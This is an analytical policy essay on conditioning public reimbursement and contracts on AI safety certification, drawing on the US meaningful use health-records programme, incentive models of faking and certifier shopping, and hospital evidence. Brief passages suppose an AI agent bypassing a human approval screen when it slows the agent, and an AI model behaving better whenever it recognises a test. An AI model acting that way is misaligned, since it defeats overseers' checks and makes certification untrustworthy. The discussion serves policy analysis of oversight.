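# Tying Public Reimbursement and Contracts to AI Safety Certification

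## How payment conditions work, and the meaningful use programme

Governments attach terms to much of the money they spend. A payment condition is a rule that makes public money, whether a reimbursement, a bonus or a contract, depend on meeting a stated requirement. The requirement is often certification, a formal finding by a body other than the buyer that a product or organisation meets a written standard. For AI safety, a hospital might receive full payment for a scan only if the AI software that helped read it holds a safety certificate, or a company might be able to sell an AI system to a ministry only after an outside body has reviewed it. Such rules appeal largely because they need no ban or new licensing regime. The worry is that people who want the money will learn to obtain the certificate while changing little else.

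The largest precedent comes from American health care. In 2011 the United States began paying hospitals and clinicians to use certified electronic health records (EHRs), the software that stores patient records and handles orders. The programme, known as meaningful use, had paid out $38.4 billion by September 2018, according to *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Active Registrations* (2018) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS is the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled people, and oversees Medicaid, the state-run insurance for people on low incomes.

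### The parties and the forms

Five parties take part in a payment condition. The payer holds the public money. The paid organisation receives it and has to meet the condition. The supplier makes the product that the condition names. A standard-setter sets the requirements for the product, and a certifier checks that the product meets them.

The payer gives money to the paid organisation, which spends some of it with the supplier. The supplier shows its product to the certifier, usually for a fee, and gets a certificate. The paid organisation cites that certificate to the payer and adds an attestation, a signed statement that it meets the requirement. The payer then releases the money based on the certificate and attestation, normally without having seen the product at work. When a government buys an AI system directly, the supplier is the paid organisation.

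In meaningful use, CMS was the payer, hospitals and clinicians were the paid organisations, and software companies were the suppliers. ONC, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, set the standards and authorised the outside bodies that tested and certified the software. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* (2010), the rule that launched the payments, describes these arrangements.

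A payment condition can take four forms. A bonus adds money for those who comply, and a reimbursement cut takes money from those who do not. An eligibility rule bars suppliers from bidding unless they already meet the requirement. A contract term binds the winning supplier after the award, and the buyer can withhold payment if the supplier breaches it.

American health policy had tried several of these before 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act* (April 2009) describes a 2008 law that gave Medicare prescribers a bonus for prescribing electronically from 2009 and, from 2012, cut payments to those who did not. On the purchasing side, an executive order of August 2006 committed federal agencies that buy or deliver health care to require information technology built on recognised standards.

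The forms differ in when the evidence has to exist. A bidder needs it once, before the award. If the supplier changes the product after that, only a contract term can cover the new version. This is a bigger gap for AI systems than for most purchases, since suppliers update them often. With a bonus, an organisation that does not want the money can ignore the condition.

### Two locks and three stages

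Congress created the programme through the HITECH Act, part of the economic stimulus law of February 2009. The first purpose of the money was to spread EHR software. At the time, the Congressional Research Service put the share of physicians with a fully functional EHR at about 5%. The Congressional Budget Office expected about 45% of hospitals to adopt health information technology by 2019 without the Act, and about 70% with it.

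Congress did not want to pay for software that sat unused, however, so the Act set two conditions for payment. The software had to be certified as meeting ONC's standards, and the provider had to show that it used the software in ways that CMS defined, which is where the name "meaningful use" comes from. CMS and ONC wrote the two sets of requirements together so that no provider would have to perform a function that lacked a software standard.

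According to the guide *EHR Incentives & Certification*, Medicare required meaningful use from the start, but Medicaid waived that condition for a year. A provider that chose Medicaid could collect its first payment just for adopting, implementing or upgrading certified software.

The use requirements became stricter in three stages. Sprague (2015), in *Meaningful Use of Health Information Technology*, describes them as of late 2015. Providers all had to meet the "core" objectives but could choose among the "menu" objectives.

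| Stage | Theme | Start | Hospitals | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capturing and sharing data | 2011 | 14 core, 5 of 10 menu | 15 core, 5 of 10 menu |
| 2 | Advancing clinical processes | 2014 | 16 core, 3 of 6 menu | 17 core, 3 of 6 menu |
| 3 | Exchanging information, improving outcomes | Optional 2017, required 2018 | 8, no menu | 8, no menu |

The government first proposed 23 compulsory objectives for hospitals and 25 for clinicians, and introduced the menu after providers objected. A later measure required that more than 5% of a clinician's patients view, download or transmit their own records. Clinicians protested that they could not be responsible for what their patients did online, and CMS lowered the threshold to one patient per clinician. But CMS still refused to give partial credit, so a provider that missed a single required threshold failed completely.

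### The money

The bonuses shrank each year to reward an early start. A clinician could receive up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare or $63,750 over six from Medicaid, according to CMS. Under the Medicare schedule in *Medicare Incentives for Physicians*, a physician who began in 2011 could collect $18,000 in the first year, then $12,000, $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000. One who waited until 2014 could collect $24,000 in all, and one who waited until 2015 got nothing.

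The Medicare penalties began in 2015. Clinicians who were not meaningful users received 99% of the normal fee that year, 98% in 2016 and 97% from 2017. For hospitals, Sprague puts the opening penalty at 25%. Under CMS's rule, this cut applied only to the annual increase in Medicare's inpatient rates, so if rates would have risen by 2%, a hospital that failed the condition got a 1.5% increase.

CMS had paid $38.4 billion by September 2018. About 5,000 hospitals received $21.8 billion of this, an average of about $4.3 million each. Clinicians received $9.6 billion through Medicare and $6.5 billion through Medicaid, and most of the small remainder went to private Medicare plans for their affiliated clinicians. Payments peaked at $10 billion for the 2013 programme year.

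Roughly $27 billion of the programme's $38 billion in payments rewarded either getting the software in place or meeting the lowest set of thresholds. Stage 1, which had the lowest thresholds, accounted for $20.1 billion of Medicare's payments, and Stage 2 for only $4.7 billion. In Medicaid, CMS's *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Medicaid Incentive Payments* (2018) records $7.2 billion for adopting, implementing or upgrading the software and $5.9 billion for meaningful use of it. This is partly because payments declined over time, so the largest came when the requirements were easiest.

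In 2018 CMS renamed the programme Promoting Interoperability. Lite, Gordon and Stern (2020) write in *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* that the new name came with a shift in focus towards exchanging data between systems and giving patients access to their records.

### One objective, from rule to payment

Computerised order entry was the first core objective for hospitals. When a doctor types a medication order into the record instead of writing it on paper, the order is legible and the software can check it for dangerous combinations. *Unofficial Recitations of Portions of 42 CFR Part 495*, a grid that pairs each Stage 1 objective with its software criterion, lists two requirements for order entry. The certified product had to let a user record, store, retrieve and modify orders for medications, laboratory tests and imaging, and the hospital had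 to have licensed professionals enter medication orders in it directly.

The rule then measured "use" as a percentage of patients. According to CMS's *CPOE for Medication Orders* (2014), more than 30% of patients admitted in the reporting period with at least one medication on their list had to have at least one medication order entered by computer, with each patient counted once.

Suppose a hospital has 4,000 such patients in its reporting period and writes ten medication orders for each. It passes Stage 1 if 1,201 of them have at least one computerised order, which could be as few as 1,201 of its 40,000 orders, or 3%. CMS also offered an optional version that counted orders instead of patients, under which the hospital would have needed 12,001 computerised orders. Stage 2 counted orders and raised the threshold to more than 60%, as CMS's *Computerized Provider Order Entry (CPOE)* specifies,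 so the hospital would have needed 24,001. Counting orders instead of patients raises this hospital's minimum about tenfold, and the higher threshold then doubles it. Real hospitals probably did not spread their computerised orders this thinly, but they could have done so and still been paid under the Stage 1 rule.

The next step was attestation, which CMS's *Attestation User Guide* (2012) describes. A hospital representative logged in to a website, entered the 15-character certification number of the hospital's software and gave the dates of the reporting period, which had to cover at least 90 days in the first year and a full year afterwards. The representative then entered whole-number numerators and denominators for some objectives and answered yes or no for others. CMS received the totals, while the patient records behind them stayed at the hospital.

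Hospitals vouched for even less when they reported clinical quality measures, a separate set of figures about the care itself. Health Data Management's *CMS Gives New EHR Meaningful Use Guidance* reports that a hospital attested only that the figures it entered were identical to the output of its certified software. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS clarifies Meaningful Use attestation requirements for hospitals*, a hospital that doubted the output could still attest, though CMS recommended that it raise the problem with its vendor. If the software miscounted, a hospital could therefore attest honestly and still send the payer wrong figures, and certification was the only safeguard against this.

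A hospital that cleared every objective received a sum that had no connection with how well it had done on any of them:

Payment = ($2,000,000 + $200 × *D*) × Medicare share × transition factor

Here *D* is the number of patients the hospital discharged in a year, counting only the 1,150th through the 23,000th. CMS's *EHR Incentive Program for Medicare Hospitals* (2013) gives this range. The Medicare share is roughly the fraction of inpatient days used by Medicare patients, adjusted for charity care. The transition factor made the payment decline each year. Washington State Health Care Authority's *Hospital Payment Calculations*, which covers the parallel Medicaid payment, lists the factor as 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% over four years.

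For a hospital with 10,000 discharges, *D* is 8,851 and the sum in brackets is $3,770,200. If Medicare's share is 40%, the hospital gets about $1.51 million in its first year and, with steady patient numbers, $3.77 million over four years. The payment is the same whether doctors entered orders by computer for 31% of patients or for 95%.

### Adopting a product and adopting a practice

Checkbox compliance means meeting a measured requirement without adopting the safety practice it was meant to bring about. It need not involve lying. Stage 1 also required hospitals to use software that warns of dangerous drug combinations and allergies, and the measure was whether the hospital had "enabled this functionality for the entire EHR reporting period". A hospital could keep the warnings on throughout, but the software might raise so many trivial alerts that doctors dismiss them by reflex, including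 one that would have prevented a death. The hospital could still truthfully report that it had met the measure and collect its payment. A hospital with the real practice would track which warnings doctors override, silence the useless ones and check whether harmful orders still get through. The certified software had to let certain users adjust the warnings, but the measure did not cover whether anyone did.

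An AI case would look much the same. Suppose a city buys an AI agent to process benefit claims, and the contract requires human approval before the agent changes a payment. The supplier can satisfy that clause with an approval screen, even if a clerk with 400 requests a day clicks through it without reading. Real human approval would need a clerk with the time and authority to refuse, and an agent that does not bypass the screen when approval slows it down. Whether the agent bypasses the screen depends on an alignment property, which is a fact about how an AI system behaves or what it aims at that should hold outside tests as well as in them. A certifier can confirm in an afternoon that the screen exists, but it is much harder to certify how the agent behaves in ordinary use, when nobody is watching.

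A hospital can buy an electronic record while its doctors still lack the joined-up information that makes the record useful for safety. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* (Snowdon, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital scores from 2018 and 2019 on a scale of digital maturity that runs from 0 to 7. A hospital at Stage 0 may still work on paper, or it may have installed an electronic record but never connected its laboratory, pharmacy and imaging systems to it.

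### The proposal to copy the model for AI

In April 2025 two radiologists, Richard Heller and Nina Kottler, called on the federal government to create a "Meaningful Use" programme for AI in medicine, as Stempniak reports in *Feds should take page from EHRs, creating ‘Meaningful Use’ program*. They argue that AI, like electronic records, has high upfront costs for the buyer, while the benefits reach the health system slowly. They therefore want "front-loaded, declining incentives" modelled on the earlier programme for electronic records. A bill then before Congress would have sped up payment for AI products, but they thought it too narrow because it covered only technical payments for tools used in hospital outpatient settings. Both hold senior posts at Radiology Partners, a radiology company that would presumably be among the recipients.

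Heller and Kottler mention that the programme could promote responsible use, but its first aim is adoption, and they warn that doctors and patients will be left waiting for AI. Adoption is a different goal from safety. A hospital can adopt an AI tool quickly but supervise it badly, so it can be right to wait until there are staff who can check the tool's output.

The analogy is also weaker on adoption. In 2009 few hospitals were buying records systems, so a subsidy could clearly increase adoption. Perez, in *AI, the healthcare industry's private sector-led revolution*, contrasts that history with AI, which private companies are driving. To the extent that hospitals will buy AI anyway, a bonus for buying it is mostly wasted, and the case for public money rests on the conditions on how they use it.

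Front-loading could even work against safety. The AMA's *Meaningful Use*, which gives the view of the main American doctors' association, whose members had to follow the rules, criticises the speed of the rollout because it "compelled physicians to purchase tools not yet optimized" for patients or doctors. An AI programme on the same schedule would pay the most in its first years, when regulators would have the least experience of what to require. A programme that put safety first would probably hold back the larger payments until the AI system had been running for some time and someone had checked how it behaved.

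## What incentive theory predicts

An organisation can meet a payment condition by adopting the required safety practice or by only producing the paperwork for it. Its choice depends on the cost of each and on how much the payer can observe. Economists have modelled this kind of choice for decades, in settings from teachers' pay to credit ratings, and much of their work also applies to hospitals and AI suppliers.

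### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may focus more on teaching the basic skills tested and spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

For a hospital, the measured task might be entering orders by computer, and the unmeasured task might be finding out which safety warnings doctors wrongly dismiss. If the payer gives a bonus of *α* for each unit of measured effort, the bonus that does the most good overall is:

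*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*² × (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what one more unit of measured and unmeasured effort is worth to the payer. The *C* terms describe how the hospital's costs rise as it does more of each task. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the hospital drops for each unit of measured effort it adds. In the denominator, *r* is the hospital's dislike of risk and *σ*² is the noise in the measure. A higher value of either makes the best bonus smaller.

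The best bonus is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces, reduced further if the measure is noisy. Suppose an hour of order entry is worth 10 to the payer and an hour of reviewing warnings is worth 30. If each extra hour of order entry takes 20 minutes away from reviewing warnings, the payer gains 10 and loses 10, so the best bonus is zero even with a perfect measure.

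Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without any reward, and that a strong bonus can draw them away from it. In their example, a homeowner can measure when a builder finishes but not how carefully the builder works. If the job is worthless without care, and time spent on one task leaves less for the other, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time.

A public payer should probably not go that far, because a hospital's tasks compete less directly. The people who install software are often not the people who review warnings. Some tasks also make each other easier, in which case *C*₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger than it would be for unrelated tasks. If computerised orders make it easier to see which warnings doctors dismiss, paying hospitals to use those orders also leads them to review more warnings.

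### When faking pays

The analysis so far assumes that the hospital does the measured task, but it could instead produce the evidence without doing the work. Suppose the bonus is 100, the real practice costs 60, and convincing paperwork costs 10. An inspector catches a hospital that fakes the evidence with probability *q*, and the hospital then loses the bonus and pays a fine *F*.

Real adoption earns 100 − 60 = 40. Faking earns 90 − *q*(100 + *F*) on average. Adoption is therefore at least as profitable when:

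*q*(100 + *F*) ≥ 50

The 50 on the right is what a faker saves by not adopting the practice. With no fine, the inspector has to catch half of all fakers. With a fine of 200, catching one in six (about 0.17) is enough.

A larger bonus does little by itself to encourage adoption, because adopters and undetected fakers both receive it. If nobody inspects, raising the bonus from 100 to 1,000 gives fakers no reason to adopt the practice. A bonus below 60 can be worse than none, because it does not cover the cost of the practice but may still cover the cost of the paperwork.

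These figures assume that the practice brings the adopter no benefit of its own. In reality a safer hospital may face fewer lawsuits, and a safer AI product may keep more customers. Any such benefit reduces the detection rate that the payer needs:

| Benefit of the practice to the adopter | Detection needed, no fine | Detection needed, fine of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
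| 40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50 or more | 0 | 0 |

An organisation with a benefit above 60 would adopt without any bonus. So if nobody inspects, the bonus changes behaviour only for organisations with a benefit between 50 and 60. The width of that range equals the cost of the paperwork. When paperwork is cheap and nobody inspects, the bonus goes mostly to organisations that fake adoption or would have adopted anyway.

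Extra paperwork deters faking only if organisations that really follow the practice can produce it more easily than those that fake it. If honest adopters also have to spend 10 on the paperwork, their total cost rises to 70 and the inspector has to catch 60% of fakers instead of 50%.

The private benefit of investing in AI safety probably differs along the supply chain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that provides a language model to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because the firms' fees do not fully pay it for the value of a safer model. This suggests a payer needs stronger checks on the provider than on the firms that use its model. However, Tsoy's analysis covers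 everyday errors, such as unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Much of the harm from a catastrophe could fall on outsiders, so the private benefit of preventing it could be far smaller.

The detection rate may also depend on the size of the fine. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Gary Becker's 1968 economic account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment, to a pair of AI models. One model answers questions and the other audits the answers. Heavier penalties deter bad answers, but the auditor then finds fewer of them and has less incentive to check.

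The same could happen to an inspector who decides how often to inspect. In the equilibrium of their model, the audit rate equals the gain from cheating divided by the penalty. With the hospital figures, a fine of 200 would cut inspections from 50% to 17% but leave the share of honest hospitals unchanged, because that share depends on the inspector's own rewards. If catching a cheat is worth 20 to the inspector, an inspection costs 5 and false alarms cost nothing, 75% of hospitals are honest whatever the fine. Behaviour may not settle at this equilibrium. A payer can also avoid the problem by committing to an inspection rate in advance.

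### Stopping at the threshold

Most payment conditions set a threshold and pay nothing for progress beyond it. Suppose a hospital gets 100 for entering orders by computer for more than 30% of patients, and each extra percentage point costs it 5. A hospital at 20% will spend about 50 to pass the threshold. One at 5% would have to spend 125, so it gives up, and one at 50% has no reason to do more. The bonus leads only hospitals that start between 10% and 30% to improve, and all of them stop just above 30%. Data on hospitals' scores can confirm or rule out this pattern.

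In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) reach a similar result for AI vendors. In their model, a vendor decides how far to open its system to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. The vendor opens the system exactly as far as the buyer requires, because opening it further would cost money and give the regulator more evidence against the vendor.

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. The vendor reduces this to 37% if its customer would find it hard to switch suppliers, and to 27% if switching is easier. Strong independent audits bring it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration, not as estimates of what audits would achieve.

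A payer can respond to faking by setting the pass mark higher than the true requirement. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, work out when this is best, using the example of carmakers that install devices to cheat emissions tests. Suppose the payer wants every hospital with a true rate of at least 30% to pass, a pass is worth 100, and each percentage point of exaggeration costs 4. The payer should set the pass mark at 55%. A hospital at 29% would have to spend 104 to reach it, which is more than the pass is worth, while a hospital at 40% would have to spend only 60.

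This rule sorts the hospitals correctly, but only because the good ones exaggerate too. A hospital at 40% fails if it reports honestly, and a public payer could hardly defend a rule that depends on false reports. The rule also works only if faking takes substantial resources. If it takes none, the test is useful only if the payer can detect the faking. Faking may take almost no resources for an AI model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test.

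Another weakness of a checklist of separate thresholds is that it usually cannot make the market both unprofitable for every non-compliant AI provider and profitable for every compliant one. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that a rule can do this only if any random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing, and checklists usually break that requirement.

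A rule might cap an AI tool's error rate at 10% for men and 10% for women. One model has an error rate of 4% for men and 14% for women, and a second model has the reverse, so both fail. A provider that randomly sends half the cases to each model would have an error rate of about 9% for each group and pass without improving either model.

### Who applies for a certificate

When checks are weak, certification costs an untrustworthy supplier little more than a trustworthy one, and the untrustworthy supplier may have more to gain from it, a problem known as adverse selection. A certificate is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy suppliers hold it at a higher rate than untrustworthy ones. Suppose 80% of suppliers are trustworthy, and 30% of those and 60% of the rest get certified. Then only 67% of certified suppliers are trustworthy, so a buyer would do better choosing at random from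 all suppliers.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested for adverse selection in the privacy and safety seals that websites display. Sites with TRUSTe, the best-known seal, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had some positive value.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion that its certified sites were less trustworthy, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before being certified. Both accounts could be true, because Edelman counted behaviour such as sending junk mail, which TRUSTe's rules did not necessarily forbid.

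Edelman suggests that weak certificates survive because some users learn slowly or trust them blindly. When payment depends on certification, a weak certificate can survive even if nobody trusts it, because suppliers still need it to get paid. Adverse selection should fade as the payment grows, because good suppliers will then apply as well. But if the checks stay weak, nearly every supplier will be certified, and the certificate will no longer help buyers choose.

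### Who chooses the certifier

Suppliers often choose and pay their own certifier, so certifiers have a reason to compete on leniency. Ordinary markets limit this. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006), a tougher certifier is less likely to approve a product, but its approval persuades more buyers. Owners of more attractive products can use friendlier certifiers, because buyers need less persuading. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole) found evidence for this among bodies that set technical standards, where friendlier bodies tended to have better standards.

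A payment condition can remove that limit. If every accepted certificate leads to the same payment, a supplier whose customers mainly want that payment loses nothing by choosing the most lenient certifier.

The closest formal model concerns credit rating agencies, which charge the firms they rate. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2010) shows that this arrangement can work well as long as a rating matters only for the information it contains. But banking rules also made the rating itself valuable, because banks had to hold five times as many reserves against a BBB+ security as against one rated AAA, the top grade. In the model, once such a regulatory advantage is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and gives every firm the top rating. Investors know this but buy anyway, because the top rating still gives them the regulatory advantage.

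This happens sooner with products that are complex and so cost more to evaluate, probably including AI systems. When the advantage is smaller, ratings may become more or less informative, but the number of high ratings always rises, according to the published version (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013). A large bonus therefore creates a trade-off for the payer, because it gives a faker more to lose but also gives certifiers more reason to approve everyone. The regulator can counter the second effect by threatening to withdraw a certifier's accreditation.

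When certifiers keep rejections secret, a rejected seller can more easily shop for a weaker certifier. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) explains that certifiers may hide the names of rejected applicants partly because sellers want to avoid the stigma. A payer could counter this secrecy by requiring suppliers to disclose failed attempts.

The payer could also change who pays the certifier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the AI companies they assess may end up "rubber stamping". It favours looking more closely at payment by insurers or regulators, but recommends no particular model because there is little evidence about which works.

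### The case for starting with a crude condition

A crude condition may still be worth having if it builds capacity that can later be used to improve safety. A hospital that buys records software only for the bonus then has the data to study its medication errors. An AI supplier that hires staff to write safety documents has people who could later run real tests. Both examples fit the case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model where doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier.

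In the faking example, suppose the first round of payments lowers the later cost of the real practice from 60 to 30. A faker then saves only 20, and the detection rate needed without a fine falls from 50% to 20%. Burnat and Davidson's model also gives some support. If the customer is completely locked in, doubling the minimum openness in their example from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of harm from about 42% to 27%, even though the vendor still does only the minimum. Raising the minimum helps there because it makes the system easier to inspect, which a requirement for more documents may not do.

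Capacity can also make faking compliance cheaper, which weakens the argument. The same software and staff can produce convincing reports, and AI can now draft much of the paperwork. Capacity helps only if it lowers the cost of the safety practice itself by more than it lowers the cost of the paperwork. The payer also has to tighten the condition later, after suppliers and hospitals have got used to the easy version.

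### Observations that would separate the predictions

Scores just above a threshold could come from false reports or from real work that stopped early, so distinguishing the two requires checking the underlying records. Burnat and Davidson note that places with strong audits may also differ in risk, which makes simple comparisons between sectors unreliable. The capacity argument is the hardest to test because it predicts better results only later, so poor results in the early years would not count against it.

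| What to observe | If the condition buys the practice | If it buys the paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Scores near a threshold | Many organisations keep improving beyond it | Scores cluster just above it and move when it moves |
| Safety work that nobody measures | It holds steady or grows | It shrinks as measured work grows |
| Independent checks of reported results | They match the reports | They come out worse than the reports |
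| A sudden increase in inspections | Reported compliance barely changes | Reported compliance falls, or spending on the practice jumps |
| Certified and uncertified products in outside tests | Certified products do better | Certified products do no better, or do worse |
| Suppliers' choice of certifier | Strict certifiers keep their customers | Suppliers move to the certifiers with the highest pass rates |
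| Safety several years later | Early adopters improve even where no payment applied | Gains stay within the measured items and fade when payment stops |

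## Hospital studies: what the payments changed and whether care became safer

Hospitals adopted electronic health records (EHRs) quickly once the payments began. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* (Kharrazi, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of non-federal hospitals with an EHR rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015. But some of those hospitals would have bought an EHR without the payments, and a hospital with an EHR is not necessarily safer than one that works on paper. The evidence on adoption is much better than the evidence on safety, mainly because researchers could compare adoption at eligible hospitals with adoption at hospitals the programme excluded.

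### How much adoption the payments caused

The American Hospital Association (2016) lists which hospitals could receive the money. Ordinary acute-care hospitals and "critical access" hospitals, which are mostly small and rural, qualified under both Medicare and Medicaid. Cancer and children's hospitals qualified under Medicaid only. Rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals did not qualify under either program.

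Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha, two health policy researchers, compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Healthcare Innovation's *Health Affairs* (2017) describes their figures as average annual increases in adoption, which the table gives in percentage points.

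| Hospitals | Before the payments | After the payments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

The difference between the two changes, about 8 points a year, is their estimate of the programme's effect.

This calculation assumes that, without the payments, eligible hospitals would also have sped up by only 3.2 points a year. That is doubtful, because new technology usually spreads slowly at first and then quickly, and eligible hospitals had already reached 15% by 2010, while the ineligible ones were further behind. Eligible hospitals might therefore have sped up more than ineligible ones even without the money, which would make 8 points too high. The estimate could also be too low if the payments led software companies to improve their products, because ineligible hospitals would then have benefited too, and the comparison would miss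 that part of the effect.

Adler-Milstein and Jha acknowledge some of this in passages that Healthcare Innovation quotes. The ineligible hospitals treat different patients, but because the programme was national, the researchers had no better comparison group. They also could not separate the effect of the payments from the effects of other parts of the HITECH Act, such as the certification programme and the regional centres that helped providers install the software.

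*Meaningful Use of EHRs Among Hospitals Ineligible for Incentives Lags behind* (Walker, Mora and colleagues, 2016) compared the same kinds of hospital from 2009 to 2013. It found that the gap between the groups widened even though their growth rates were similar, which appears to conflict with the earlier result. The two findings would make sense together if the growth rates are proportional. For example, if eligible hospitals went from 15% to 45% and ineligible ones from 3% to 9%, both groups would have tripled, but the eligible group would have gained 30 percentage points and the ineligible group only 6. The payments therefore seem to have had a large effect when growth is measured in percentage points, but none when it is measured proportionally.

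Percentage points are the better measure here because the payer wants to know how many more hospitals have the software, and a share that starts at 3% can easily triple. Walker and colleagues' data also start only two years before the payments, so they show little about the earlier trend. The estimate of 8 percentage points is therefore the better guide, although it is probably somewhat high.

If adoption started at 15% in 2010 and grew 14.2 percentage points a year, it would reach 86% by 2015, close to the share Kharrazi and colleagues report. Without the programme's 8 points a year, it would have reached about 46%. The Congressional Budget Office had expected adoption to reach about 45% without the Act, but not until 2019.

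Hospitals had received $20.9 billion through 2015. If the programme raised EHR adoption by 8 percentage points a year for five years, then 40% of the roughly 5,000 paid hospitals, or 2,000, had an EHR in 2015 because of it. That is roughly $10.5 million per additional hospital, more than the average payment of about $4.2 million because the programme also paid hospitals that would have had the software anyway. If the true effect was half as large, the cost per additional hospital doubles to about $21 million.

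Most of the additional hospitals would probably have bought an EHR eventually, so the payments brought those purchases forward. On the same assumptions, the programme had added about 6,000 hospital-years of EHR use by the end of 2015, at roughly $3.5 million each. The cost per hospital-year is lower if the payments continued to add use after 2015. Adler-Milstein told the University of Michigan that the money might not yet feel well spent but would in a decade.

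Adler-Milstein and Jha suspect that the payments worked because many hospitals already planned to buy an EHR, and that the money "may have simply moved it up on the priority list". They note that programmes that pay hospitals for better care have had mixed results, and that earlier analyses found no effect of the Act on outpatient departments. If they are right, the programme's success with adoption is a poor guide to what would happen if a government paid for a safety practice that few organisations planned to adopt.

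### Which functions spread

Hospitals adopted some EHR functions faster than others. Kharrazi and colleagues tracked adoption from 2006 to 2014 on a 0-to-7 scale of digital maturity. The share of hospitals at Stage 4 or above, where clinicians enter orders by computer, rose from about 6% in 2008 to about 68% in 2014. Few had reached Stage 6 by then, where nurses scan bar codes to match each drug to the patient and the software gives guidance on all clinical work. Kharrazi and colleagues forecast that the number of hospitals at Stage 6 would not peak until 2026.

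Certification required all the functions in Stages 1 to 3. Kharrazi and colleagues credit the payments with moving hospitals through these stages faster, but their data only partly support this, because the number of hospitals at Stage 2 peaked in 2007, two years before Congress passed the Act.

Later scores on the scale look much worse, but hospitals probably did not go backwards. Snowdon and colleagues cite a study that placed about 74% of the American hospitals it sampled at Stage 0. Nearly all hospitals had an EHR by then, so most of those at Stage 0 had presumably bought one without connecting it to all their other systems, which the 2018 version of the scale requires for Stage 1.

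Nearly all hospitals acquired software that let patients view their records online, but few patients used it. The share of hospitals with such software rose from 24% in 2012 to 97% in 2017 (Barker, Chang and colleagues, 2024, *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care*). In 2016, the average hospital gave online access to 90% of its patients, but only 12% used it (Murphy, Wang and Boland, 2020, *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds*).

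Barker and colleagues report that the share of Americans who were offered online access and used it rose from a quarter in 2014 to 57% in 2022. This somewhat supports the argument that a crude condition can build capacity that becomes useful later, although a 2016 law that made it harder to withhold health data may also have contributed to the increase.

Hospitals also became able to send records before they could make good use of the ones they received. In 2014, 78% of hospitals could send patient information electronically to other organisations, but only 40% could integrate what they received into their own records. Under the meaningful use measure for exchange, a hospital got credit for sending a summary of the patient's care, whether or not the receiving hospital could use it. By 2023 the gap had narrowed, with 92% of hospitals able to send information and 78% able to integrate it.

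Some hospitals postponed safety work to meet the requirements, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Slight, Berner and colleagues gathered the experiences of 35 people from hospitals, universities and government agencies in *Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records*. Before the payments, the University of Washington was developing software to detect sepsis early, to spot patients at risk of sudden decline and to reduce pneumonia in patients on ventilators. It deferred these projects, which addressed leading causes of harm, and moved the programmers and analysts to meaningful use, which brought in money. Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital group, reported similar delays. These accounts come from people with strong views on the programme and do not establish how common the delays were or whether they harmed patients.

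### Testing whether the software catches dangerous orders

The best national evidence on the safety of these systems comes from a test run by the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that rates hospitals. Hospitals take the test voluntarily as part of an annual survey. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes how the test works and reports ten years of results.

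A hospital downloads a set of invented patients, with their diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results, and enters them into its own EHR as if they had been admitted. A clinician then orders medication for them. Many of the orders would seriously harm a real patient, and experts drew almost all of these from real cases of injury or death. One example is an order to inject the cancer drug vincristine into the fluid around the spine instead of into a vein. The clinician records whether the software warns about or blocks each order. If the test has 40 dangerous orders and the software catches 26, the hospital scores 65%.

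Some of the orders need only basic checks, such as whether the patient is allergic to the drug or already takes one that interacts with it. Others need advanced checks, which compare the order with the patient's age, diagnosis or laboratory results.

The test has some protection against gaming. It includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals whose software warns about too many of them. Hospitals have at most six hours to finish, and each gets a slightly different set of questions. But hospital staff run the test and enter the results themselves. A hospital could presumably turn on extra warnings for the day, and probably only an audit would catch this.

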